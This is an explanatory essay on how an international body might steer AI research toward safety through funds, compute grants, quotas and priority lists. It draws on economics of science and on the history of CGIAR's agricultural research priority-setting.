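# Could an international body steer AI research toward safety?

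## What does it mean to steer research rather than restrict it?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the agreements and bodies through which several countries try to shape how people build and use AI systems. Most proposals would restrict what a company or a state may build. Others would steer research by changing what researchers work on, through funding, computing power, access to AI models, promises to buy results, or requirements to spend a set share of a budget on particular research. An international body can sometimes steer research with money alone, without the power to stop people that restriction requires.

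A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, comes close to pure restriction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so the rule limits the computation used to train any one model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, because better algorithms would let small runs achieve what only large ones achieve now.

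The Alignment Project, a fund that began in 2025, offers researchers up to £1 million each for work on making AI systems do what people intend. The money comes from governments, companies and philanthropies. The UK AI Security Institute, which leads the fund, gives the total as £27 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund forbids nothing, so a company that isn't interested in it can ignore it and train whatever it likes.

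Rules on how companies use their computing power can both steer and restrict research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could make AI companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. The 25% minimum would steer research toward safety, while leaving at most 5% for making models more capable would restrict that work.

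Whether a safety quota slows AI progress depends on where the computing power comes from, according to a model of a single company in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026). If the company takes chips away from its customers, its work on stronger models keeps its share, and new capabilities arrive on the same dates as they would without the quota. If it takes the chips from that work instead, progress slows. So the same quota can steer one company's research without slowing its progress, but partly restrict another's. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a milder measure, incentives that would move resources from automated AI research into safety work or wider use of AI once that research crosses a risk threshold.

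Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) make much the same distinction in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, where they separate an international body's possible research and diffusion functions from its rulemaking and enforcement functions. At the time, they could list no existing international effort under safety research.

Steering research can complement restricting it. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until, among other possible conditions, alignment research has a years-long record of solving its problems, but a halt does not by itself fund that research. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), which defends publicly funded AI, argues more generally that regulation can curb harmful behaviour but builds little. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, goes further and would put international research first, with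 regulation following its findings. But a grant to one laboratory does not stop work at another, and if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, findings that arrive after a disastrous training run will be useless.

### Alignment, capabilities and compute

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The field is broad. Among the UK fund's first 60 grants, one pays Stanford researchers to make the outcome of training easier to predict, and another pays economists at Yale and MIT to apply the theory of incentives to AI systems. Safety research includes alignment research, plus work on measuring, monitoring and limiting the risks of AI. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, by training stronger models or finding better training methods.

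Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. A frontier company, meaning one that develops the most capable models, mainly uses its compute to serve customers, do capabilities research and do safety research. All three need the same chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Gan's baseline assumes that 50% of compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan also reports that, according to one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

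Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) do not think anyone can sort activities by whether they actually improve capabilities, so they settle for a definition that errs toward counting activities as capabilities work. How much this difficulty matters depends on who is using the definition. A fund that misjudges an application wastes one grant, but a rule that requires companies to do "safety research" gives every company a reason to relabel its existing work.

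### Why safety research may go short of money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety, whose benefits reach rivals and the public while the costs fall on whoever funds it. This lets each party wait for somebody else to pay.

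Suppose, for example, that a research project costs $10 million and each of five countries would gain $4 million from the published results. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost, but no country will pay alone because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. The table gives the outcomes, in millions of dollars, when some of the five split the cost equally.

| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
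|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | n/a |

At least three countries must share the cost for each of them to gain more than it pays, and every country would rather be one of the two that pay nothing. In general, if *n* countries each gain *b* from a project that costs *c*, this problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*. An international body can help by collecting pledges in which each country agrees to pay $2 million if all five do. A country that refuses then loses the project, whereas before it could benefit without paying.

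Real negotiations are harder than this because countries would have to reveal what the research is worth to them, and each has a reason to understate it. But a country with enough at stake may not need the others. If one of the five stood to gain $12 million, it would do better to pay the whole $10 million than go without. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position, and suggest that great powers might provide some AI safety for their own reasons.

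Companies weigh similar costs and benefits, but they also have to compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares safety research to basic science, since both have high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others.

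Still, companies do pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, so its developer can recover some of its safety spending through higher fees. Competition among the businesses generally increases that safety spending. In Frazier's example from another industry, American insurers came to pay for crash tests because safer cars meant fewer claims. In both cases, the payer gets a good part of the benefit. This isn't true when the harm falls on people who aren't customers of any of these companies, such as the victims of fake intimate images.

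So the public-good argument is strong for some safety research and weak for the rest. It also doesn't establish how much funding safety research should get. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. That is a reason to suspect that safety research is underfunded, but proving it would require some idea of the right ratio between the two.

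### Six instruments, and the power each one needs

A body that wants to steer research has roughly six instruments, which the table sets out from the least demanding to the most.

| Instrument | What the body does | What the body needs |
|---|---|---|
| Priority list | Names the questions that matter most | Experts whom funders trust |
| Pooled fund | Allocates several donors' money by common rules | Money, and donors willing to let the body choose |
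| Compute grant | Gives researchers time on chips | Chips of its own, or companies that donate them |
| Purchase promise | Commits to buy or subsidise a product that meets set requirements | Money that sellers believe will still be there in some years, and a test for the product |
| Joint laboratory | Hires researchers and runs experiments itself | A lasting budget, staff, chips and access to companies' models |
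| Required share | Makes companies devote a minimum part of their compute or budget to safety | A law or treaty, and auditors inside the companies |

The Singapore list is the clearest example of the first. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it in the hope that it can "inform research funding", but funders are free to ignore it. The Alignment Project combines the next two. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the cloud provider AWS and the frontier company Anthropic supply compute alongside the cash grants.

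The purchase promise comes from global health, where economists call it an advance market commitment. Ho and colleagues cite Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries and has used such commitments with manufacturers. The promise works when the buyer can describe the product before anyone has made it, as with a vaccine. Buyers can't yet describe "an aligned AI system" well enough for this, but a body could perhaps promise to buy something narrower, such as a monitoring tool that catches a stated fraction of planted sabotage attempts.

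Ho and colleagues expect the problems with a joint laboratory to involve AI companies. Developers may refuse to give it access to models that outsiders could copy, and it might draw safety researchers away from the organizations building the systems.

Only the required share binds people who would rather not take part. The other five influence people who want the money, chips or access, and their value depends on additionality, meaning the amount of research that happens only because of the funding. A grant doesn't steer research if it pays for a study that its author would have done anyway.

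Funding safety and requiring it also put the cost on different parties. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, fines raise safety spending without costing the regulator anything, but they cut the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the regulator has to pay for them.

### Influence and capture

Donors to a research body can give unrestricted funding, which the recipient spends as it chooses, or earmarked funding, which must go to a purpose the donor has picked. A government that will pay only for work on AI-enabled cyberattacks is influencing a safety fund, but this is acceptable as long as the work belongs to the fund's mission and the fund can decline the money.

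Capture is narrower than influence. A donor, company, state or professional group captures a body when it both controls the body's priorities and uses that control for ends other than the body's mission. A company that supplies a fifth of a fund's money and argues in meetings for more research on its favourite method has influence. If the same company can veto grants, and uses the veto to block studies that might reflect badly on its products, it has captured the fund. Capture can also happen without any payment. Specialists on a funding panel have captured its agenda if they keep funding their own specialism because they enjoy those problems, even if they sincerely believe they haven't.

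The example of the company is realistic. OpenAI, a frontier AI company, contributes £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Transformer reported that a member of OpenAI's board was among the fund's advisers at its launch. These ties give OpenAI a way to influence research that concerns its own products, though they don't show that it has captured the fund. They are a reason to ask who writes the criteria, who can block a grant, and whether the fund could survive the company's departure, all of which are easier to establish than motive.

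Frazier counts independence, along with money and expertise, among the essentials of risk research, and suggests that the need to please political and financial backers may explain why life scientists have understudied the risks of new technologies to poorer countries. A harder case is a donor who dominates a body in good faith, to serve the body's mission. This is not capture by the definition used here, but it would become capture if the donor's motives changed.

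### Why compare AI with agriculture and global health

Crop research for poor farmers and drug research for poor patients have large benefits, but companies leave much of this work undone because the people who benefit cannot pay much. Governments and foundations responded by setting up international bodies. In agriculture, they have done this since 1971 through the network of research centres now known as CGIAR. Between them, the two fields have tried priority lists, pooled funds, joint laboratories and purchase promises for long enough that outsiders can see what the research produced and who ended up choosing it. They mostly did this without prohibiting anything, so their record is about as close as one can get to a test of steering without restriction.

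Two differences limit the comparison. The first is that private companies hold the main resources in AI. A publicly funded plant breeder can own the fields and the seed collection, but an AI safety researcher outside the companies usually has neither the chips nor the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a widening gap between the systems that developers use internally and those that outsiders can study. Even a well-funded body might therefore be unable to buy what its researchers need.

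The other is speed. Breeding a new crop variety commonly takes about a decade, so a committee that spends two years agreeing on priorities loses little. The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, according to the same report, while major laws take years to draft and put into effect. Casper and colleagues revised the Singapore list about a year after its first edition, adding a heading on how society can withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was falling short. A three-year grant awarded under the first edition would still have had about two years to run.

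## Does paying for research change what scientists work on?

A funder that wants to steer research has to persuade scientists to leave their current work for work it prefers. The best measurement of how much this costs comes from US medical research, where scientists switched only to topics close to their own, and getting them to switch was expensive. Even when scientists do switch, the money may push up salaries or pay for studies somebody would have done anyway.

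### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, runs open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a single competition on topics the NIH has chosen. Some calls respond to requests from members of Congress for work on particular diseases, and others fill gaps that staff have noticed in the NIH's portfolio. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the calls to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change topic.

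Myers measured the distance between each call and each scientist's earlier papers with an algorithm that compared their words and gave more weight to rare terms. Myers then took about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one call, and estimated how the chance of an application varied with the distance, the money on offer and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. About one pair in 1,800 resulted in an application. If a scientist is as likely to apply to a distant call with a lot of money as to a nearby call with little, the difference in money is the amount needed to make up for the extra distance.

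The effect of rivals was hard to measure because an attractive call draws more applicants, so simply counting them would make competition itself look attractive. Myers instead used the distances and the features of each call to predict who would apply, and used the predicted number of applicants.

Scientists needed about four times as much expected grant money (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to take on a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. The abstract of a 2018 draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million per year. One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against a relative of HIV in monkeys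 would be one standard deviation further away.

Scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how similar a call was to their own work than on how much money it offered. In the versions of the analysis that put both on a common scale, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of an application roughly three to nine times as much as the same increase in funding. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

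Targeted calls may still be more than worth their extra cost, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists. After adjusting for differences between applicants and projects, he found that winning a targeted grant raised the journal impact of a scientist's later papers by about 7%, the same as winning an open one. So targeted calls seem to work well for finding capable scientists who already work on similar topics, but to be an expensive way of getting others to switch.

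Myers's price may be too high for other fields. Single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, whereas an AI researcher who moves from capabilities to safety can keep using the same chips and much of the same code. The NIH also aims many calls at neglected topics, and if scientists avoid those topics for reasons other than the cost of switching, Myers's price will overstate that cost. But the price buys only a temporary change. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, report Myers's finding that winners' papers at first resembled the call closely but drifted away from it after a few years. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, quotes Myers's 2018 draft as concluding that lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments".

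In their own study, Mancuso and Broström followed scientists after 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018, comparing winners, losers and similar scientists who had not applied. The applicants' research moved toward the topic of the call more than the non-applicants' did, but there was no statistically significant difference between winners and losers. Perhaps the call steered research but the grants didn't, because writing a proposal gave applicants new ideas and collaborators and the losers then found money elsewhere. Or perhaps the applicants were already heading toward the topic, and neither the call nor the grants steered them.

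Any fund that keeps its rejected applications can make the same comparison, which is about the most direct test of additionality available. The comparison needs care in AI because a rejected applicant may stay on the topic but lack the chips to study it properly. A grant could then add a lot of research without changing anyone's direction.

### When the money goes into salaries

A hypothetical field has 500 researchers who cost $200,000 each, or $100 million in all. A new fund adds $30 million. If qualified people were easy to find, the field could hire 150 more. But if only 50 more people can do the work, employers will bid against each other until 550 researchers share $130 million, or about $236,000 each. The 30% increase in spending will then have increased the number of researchers by only 10%.

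Most research spending goes to pay, and higher wages do little to increase the number of scientists, at least at first. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US scientists' and engineers' wages rose significantly when the government spent more on research, especially for specialists employed by the defence industry, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might therefore be 30 to 50% too high.

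The rise in wages also affects employers who receive no public money. Goolsbee, quoted in Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, gives the example of computer manufacturers, who have to pay more for electrical engineers when the government is hiring them too. Some private research then becomes too expensive to do, which economists call crowding out.

Crowding out is a loss if the aim is more research of every kind. If the aim is to steer research, the effect depends on where the researchers come from. An alignment fund that attracts someone from a capabilities team has crowded out capabilities research, which may be what its donors wanted. If it attracts someone from a university safety group, it has only moved safety research and made it more expensive.

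Other evidence is more favourable to public funding. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studied changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War, and found that increases outside defence led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* points out that increases in US research funding also tend to be followed by more new PhDs and researchers. AEI's *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* summarises a literature review which found that federal research stimulates private research instead of replacing it. These results can be reconciled with Goolsbee's, since his largest wage effects were in defence-related work and the number of scientists can grow in the long run.

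Training a researcher takes years, which AI safety may not have. Still, if people are the bottleneck, it makes sense to pay to train more of them. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, observe that most innovation policies subsidise companies and assume that new inventors will follow. If they don't, the subsidies may only raise wages. Students also have less past work to abandon, so Myers's switching costs should be lower for them. When Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked US academics about hypothetical grants, longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, so a young researcher may need a secure job more than a long grant.

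### Why researchers crowd into the leading field

Myers and Goolsbee studied what happens when a funder adds money to a field. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) asked why researchers choose one field over another, and whether a funder can permanently reverse that choice. Their model has two kinds of technology, clean and dirty.

1. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses to work on clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from it for one period.
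2. Scientists choose the field with the higher expected profit. This depends on the chance of success, the price of what the machines produce, the size of the market and how advanced the technology already is. The last factor matters because a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.
3. A high price favours the backward field, because its product is scarce. Existing progress favours the advanced field. Which effect wins depends on how easily buyers can replace one product with the other.
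4. If they can replace it easily, the advanced field wins. When dirty technology starts far enough ahead, every scientist works on it, its lead grows, and the environment eventually collapses.

The third step has a simple formula behind it. Let *C* and *D* be the levels of clean and dirty technology. If success is equally likely in both fields, and leaving aside a small correction for progress in the current period, clean research earns (*C*/*D*)ᵏ times as much as dirty research, where

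*k* = (1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1).

Here *α* is the share of machines in production and *ε* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers switch between the two products when relative prices change. The products are substitutes if *ε* is above 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, which buyers want together. With *α* = 1/3 and *ε* = 4, *k* is 2. Clean technology researchers then earn a quarter as much if their technology is half as advanced, and a sixteenth as much if it is a quarter as advanced.

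A subsidy multiplies the profit from clean research, and if it is large enough, all the scientists switch. Clean technology then improves while dirty technology stands still. Once clean technology has caught up, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the subsidy can end. Delay makes this more expensive because each year of dirty research puts clean technology further behind.

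A temporary subsidy is enough only if the two products are close substitutes. If they are weaker substitutes, scientists stay in the clean field after the subsidy ends, but economic growth keeps raising the output of the dirty product, so the government has to go on regulating it.

Car makers behave somewhat like the scientists in the model. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues studied car patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies with a history of patenting one kind also tended to keep patenting it.

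### A subsidy, a tax and a mixture

In the model, the best policy combines a research subsidy with a tax on the dirty product. The tax makes polluters pay for the harm they do now. The subsidy encourages clean research, which earns scientists less than it is worth because they profit from an invention for one period while later scientists build on it indefinitely. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be much higher than the pollution justifies.

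An example with invented numbers shows this for AI. A capabilities project pays researchers 10 and a safety project pays them 2, so they choose capabilities. But each AI product in use, including the one the capabilities project produces, causes 3 in harm to outsiders, and a safety project is worth 6 to later researchers, who pay nothing for it. Society therefore gains 7 (10 − 3) from the capabilities project and 8 (2 + 6) from the safety project. Two older AI products are already on the market, one earning 5 and the other 2. Each also causes 3 in harm, so only the first is worth keeping.

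| Policy | Capabilities project pays | Safety project pays | Older product earning 5 | Older product earning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | Stays | Stays |
| Subsidy of 9 | 10 | 11 | Stays | Stays |
| Tax of 9 | 1 | 2 | Closes | Closes |
| Subsidy of 6 and tax of 3 | 7 | 8 | Stays | Closes |

All three policies move researchers into safety research. But the subsidy leaves a harmful product on the market and costs 50% more than the mixture, while the tax takes a useful product off the market. Only the mixture also removes the harmful product and keeps the useful one.

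Combining the tax with the subsidy also lets the subsidy end sooner. If each round of safety research raises what the next round pays by 1, a safety project will pay 8 without the subsidy after six rounds, which is more than the 7 a capabilities project pays after tax. Without the tax, the safety project would have to pay 11, which takes nine rounds.

### Does the energy model fit AI?

Safety and capabilities research compete for the same people and chips, much as clean and dirty energy research compete for scientists. But the results of safety and capabilities research look more like complements. Someone who buys solar power needs less coal power, but nobody buys safety research in place of a capable AI model. Customers want a model that is both capable and safe.

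This changes the predictions a good deal. With *α* = 1/3 and *ε* = 0.5, *k* is −1/3, and research in a field that is half as advanced now pays about 26% more. Researchers go to the less advanced field without any subsidy, and a temporary subsidy does not affect where they work in the long run. In AI, companies would hurry to fix whatever safety problems are holding back their sales, much as the developer does in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Public grants for that kind of safety research would mostly fund work that companies would have done anyway. Grants should achieve more on problems that customers will not pay to solve, such as harms to people outside the market or dangers that appear only in later models.

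If the clean and dirty products are complements, long-run growth in the model requires ever more of the dirty product, so only an end to growth prevents disaster. This result fits AI badly, because each unit of the dirty product always does the same damage in the model, whereas safety research is supposed to make each AI system less harmful. Safety research is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney than a wind farm. A power company has little reason to buy a filter if it can pollute for free, so inventing a better one may achieve little without a tax or a rule. A good filter can also keep a coal plant open for longer, just as safety work can make stronger models easier to sell or even help to build them.

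The case against delay is also weaker in AI. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that progress on fossil fuels does not help renewable energy. But safety researchers study the models that capabilities researchers build, and some problems are hard to study until models exhibit them. Waiting could therefore make some safety projects easier, though it also leaves less time before the dangers arrive.

Subsidies can even backfire when companies are racing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competitors who trade safety against performance as they develop a new AI system. If safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that bring the competitors' abilities closer together lead them to cut corners on safety. If they disagree enough about how much performance is lost, a subsidy does more good when it goes to the one who thinks the loss is large. An international body could therefore reduce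 safety by giving cheap compute to companies that are behind without tying it to safety work.

Taxing the harm would avoid some of these problems, but it is difficult in practice. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI is hard to define and measure, that particular harms are hard to trace to particular companies, and that companies may move to countries with lower taxes. Countries could discourage such moves by agreeing on a common rate. The policy that works best in the model combines a tax with payments for safety research. A research fund can only make the payments, and they have to be larger when there is no tax. In the example above, a fund acting alone has to add more than 8 to each safety project before researchers switch. If governments taxed the harm at 3, the fund would need to add only a little over 5.

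## How did agricultural research centres set shared priorities, and what did they achieve?

A funder that cannot cheaply persuade scientists to change topic can instead set up an institute and hire people to work on its chosen problem. Two American foundations did this for rice and wheat in the 1960s, and governments joined them in 1971 to form CGIAR. The new rice and wheat varieties were worth many times what the research cost. But this success is better evidence for funding good institutes steadily than for the way CGIAR ranked its priorities, because the foundations had chosen rice and wheat before CGIAR began ranking.

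### From two foundations to a group of donors

In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation started a programme in Mexico to grow more wheat, maize, beans and potatoes. Norman Borlaug's team bred wheat with Japanese genes for short stems, which hold up heavy heads of grain that would topple a taller plant. Farmers received the new wheat in 1961, and Mexican yields doubled within seven years, according to CGIAR's official history.

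Rockefeller wanted to do the same for rice in Asia but could not afford it alone. The Ford Foundation paid for the buildings, Rockefeller supplied scientists and running costs, and the International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960. Six years later it released IR8, a short, high-yielding rice. By the 1974–75 season such varieties covered almost 30% of India's rice land and about 65% of the Philippines'. The Mexican programme became a similar centre for maize and wheat in 1966, and the foundations set up two more centres, in Nigeria and Colombia, in 1967.

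The centres' early goal was simple enough that they didn't need a committee to set it. McCalla (2014), in *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?*, quotes the rice institute's first director as wanting to "double the pile of rice".

By 1971 the four centres needed about $10 million a year, and the two foundations were giving $3 million each. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, proposed that governments share the cost. After two years of meetings, 17 donors formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now known only as CGIAR. The donors were the governments of eight rich countries, three foundations, two regional development banks, a Canadian research agency, the World Bank and two United Nations agencies. Five more governments attended for two-year terms to represent the developing regions.

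McNamara had suggested a consortium or a research fund. The donors decided against pooling their money, and preferred the name "consultative group" because it sounded less binding. CGIAR's members made decisions by consensus, but each chose which centres to support and how much to give. The centres were also independent, with their own boards and legal status.

### Who chose the research?

Most of the donors' representatives were not scientists, so they appointed a Technical Advisory Committee to advise them on what was worth funding. Its twelve members, half of them from developing countries, served as individuals, not as government representatives. They looked for gaps in research, recommended feasibility studies and new centres, and evaluated the existing centres. They could also be slow to approve proposals. Between 1971 and 1976 the committee discussed fish farming eleven times, vegetables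 nine times and the water buffalo seven times, and CGIAR set up no centre for any of them in those years.

The committee had no money of its own. It recommended a budget for each centre, the donors endorsed the budgets together, and then each donor gave to whichever centres it liked. Until the mid-1990s, the World Bank kept funding close to the plan by giving its own contribution to centres that other donors had left short. If the committee recommended $10 million for a centre and the other donors gave $8 million, the Bank could add the missing $2 million. The World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2002) calls this the "donor of last resort" model, and reports a widely held view among those involved that nothing else enforced the committee's priorities. One donor with a minority of the money could hold the whole system to a shared plan, as long as the others did not give any centre more than the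 committee recommended.

Most of the money was also unrestricted. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) puts the unrestricted share at about 80% in 1971. This let a centre keep its plant breeders, laboratories and trial fields through the decade or so that a new variety can take, whereas a three-year grant might end before there was anything to show. McCalla, who once chaired the Technical Advisory Committee, thinks this was the cleverest part of the design. He says unrestricted funding got aid agencies to pay for long-term research but "kept aid professionals from setting research agendas". The World Bank and the US aid agency made this possible with long-term commitments that sometimes covered 35% of all costs. McCalla, who is well informed but an insider, adds that he knows of no good research organisation that has lasted on short-term project money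 alone.

In return, the centres accepted regular inspection. Under rules adopted in 1974, donors discussed every centre's programme and budget each year, and an outside panel reviewed each centre about every five years. Other panels compared work on one subject across several centres. The first outside panels, which reviewed the rice institute and the maize and wheat centre, praised the science and reassured donors that their money was well spent. Funding rose from $21 million in 1972 to $141 million in 1980, when there were 13 centres. The reviews were less effective at closing centres. By McCalla's count, CGIAR closed only one outright in its first forty years.

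### Ranking crops and regions

The committee started with congruence analysis, which divides research money in proportion to the value of what farmers produce. If research can improve any crop by 1%, it gains ten times as much from a crop worth $10 billion as from one worth $1 billion. McCalla and Ryan point out in *Setting Agricultural Research Priorities* that the method ignores who benefits and what happens to the soil, and that it assumes research is equally likely to succeed on every crop.

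In the 1970s the committee used its judgement to correct for this, giving extra credit to sources of protein and to crops that very poor people ate, such as millet and cassava. It also considered how much research rich countries had already done. According to the CGIAR Technical Advisory Committee, the share of spending on legumes rose from 8% in the early 1970s to about 13% in the late 1980s, while the share on livestock doubled to nearly 20%. But the committee did not tie its judgements to budgets, so nobody could easily compare the results with the reasons for funding the work. In the late 1980s the donors asked for a more quantitative method that would lead to budget allocations.

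### The 1992 exercise, step by step

The review that the CGIAR Technical Advisory Committee completed in 1992 was its most ambitious attempt.

1. The committee divided the developing world into 21 zones by region and climate.
2. It worked out each zone's share of farm output, of people living on less than $370 a year, and of usable land. These stood for productivity, poverty and sustainability. The average of the three shares gave the zone a baseline score, and the scores added up to 1,000.
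3. It adjusted the scores for nine indicators: the gap between actual and possible yields, malnutrition, GDP per head, growth in food demand, deforestation, soil erosion, the number of local scientists, the size of countries and the need for food aid.
4. It used the adjusted scores to revalue each crop according to where farmers grew it.
5. It compared the results with current spending and decided what to change.

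The third step follows a simple formula. If *b* is a zone's baseline score, one indicator changes it to

*b*[1 + *w*(*m* − *M*)].

Here *m* measures the zone's need on a scale from 0 to 1, *M* is the average need across all zones, weighted by the zones' baseline scores, and *w* is the weight of the indicator. The committee set *w* at 0.5 for all nine indicators. Needs above the average balance those below it, so the total stays at 1,000 and one zone can gain only if another loses.

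The committee illustrated this with GDP per head, using whole regions instead of zones. Latin America had the highest GDP per head, at $1,847, so its need was 0. Sub-Saharan Africa had $294, or 16% of that, so its need was 0.84. The average need was 0.57. Sub-Saharan Africa's baseline of 182 therefore rose by 182 × 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.57), or about 25 points, while Latin America's fell by about 61.

The table shows the result for farming, in percent, next to what CGIAR spent in each region. The 1996 figures come from a later report by the committee.

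| Region | Farm output | Poor people | Usable land | Baseline | After nine indicators | Spending in 1991 | Target for 1998 | Spending in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 9.1 | 16.2 | 29.4 | 18.2 | 34.0 | 43 | 39 | 40 |
| West Asia and North Africa | 9.3 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Asia | 59.0 | 72.1 | 27.9 | 53.0 | 39.5 | 29 | 33 | 31 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 22.6 | 6.3 | 35.2 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 15 | 17 | 18 |

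Africa's share depended heavily on choices that others could reasonably have made differently. It would have received 9% based on output alone. Counting poor people and land doubled that, and the nine indicators nearly doubled it again. Deforestation accounted for about 30% of the second increase. If the committee had set the weight at 1 instead of 0.5, Africa's share would have reached 47%. Africa was getting 43%, so the choice of weight determined whether it appeared to have too much money or too little.

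The committee chose 0.5 because it thought a higher weight would give the indicators too much influence over the baseline. McCalla, who chaired the committee at the time, and Ryan concede that any weight is arbitrary and that the results were extremely sensitive to it. Whether an indicator should raise or lower a zone's priority was also open to argument. The committee favoured poorer zones because they could not pay for their own research, but it acknowledged a case for favouring richer ones, where strong national programmes could do more with the research.

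For crops, the CGIAR Technical Advisory Committee used the formula to find mismatches, then debated each one. The table gives some examples, as percentages of spending on farm commodities.

| Commodity | Share by formula | Share in 1991 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 19.2 | 18.4 | Keep level |
| Wheat and barley | 6.7 | 10.8 | Keep level |
| Maize | 6.1 | 9.7 | Keep level |
| Groundnut | 5.4 | 2.2 | Modest increase |
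| Beans | 2.3 | 5.4 | Modest cut |
| Livestock | 25.8 | 26.1 | Modest cut |

The committee followed the formula for groundnut and beans. It did not for wheat, because past wheat research had been so successful and the committee distrusted the market prices behind the figures. Livestock funding appeared to match the formula's 25.8%, but that figure included animals in regions where CGIAR did no research on them. Without those animals the figure fell to 16.5%, so the committee recommended a cut. It also admitted that an open method brings a "temptation to choose modifiers and weights to yield particular outcomes", but the openness also let anyone who suspected this change the weights and compare the results.

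The recommendations had some effect. The CGIAR Technical Advisory Committee's *CGIAR Priorities and Strategies for Resource Allocation During 1998-2000* (1996) reports that all four regional shares had moved in the recommended direction, although Asia's had risen by only half as much as planned. The committee had wanted a significant cut to pigeonpea research, which did not happen. Support for plant breeding had declined, against the committee's wishes.

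A bigger problem was that the formula measured need but not what research could achieve. McCalla and Ryan note that the committee considered the chance of success only informally, at the end. Africa, for example, already received the largest share of the money in 1991, yet the committee judged that results there had generally fallen below expectations and thought that many of the region's problems were political. A list of AI risks ranked by severity would have the same gap, since researchers may not know how to reduce the worst risk.

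### What would have happened without the new varieties?

Yields rose greatly after 1960, but farmers also bought more fertiliser and governments built irrigation. To work out how much of the rise came from research, economists have to estimate what farmers would have harvested without the research.

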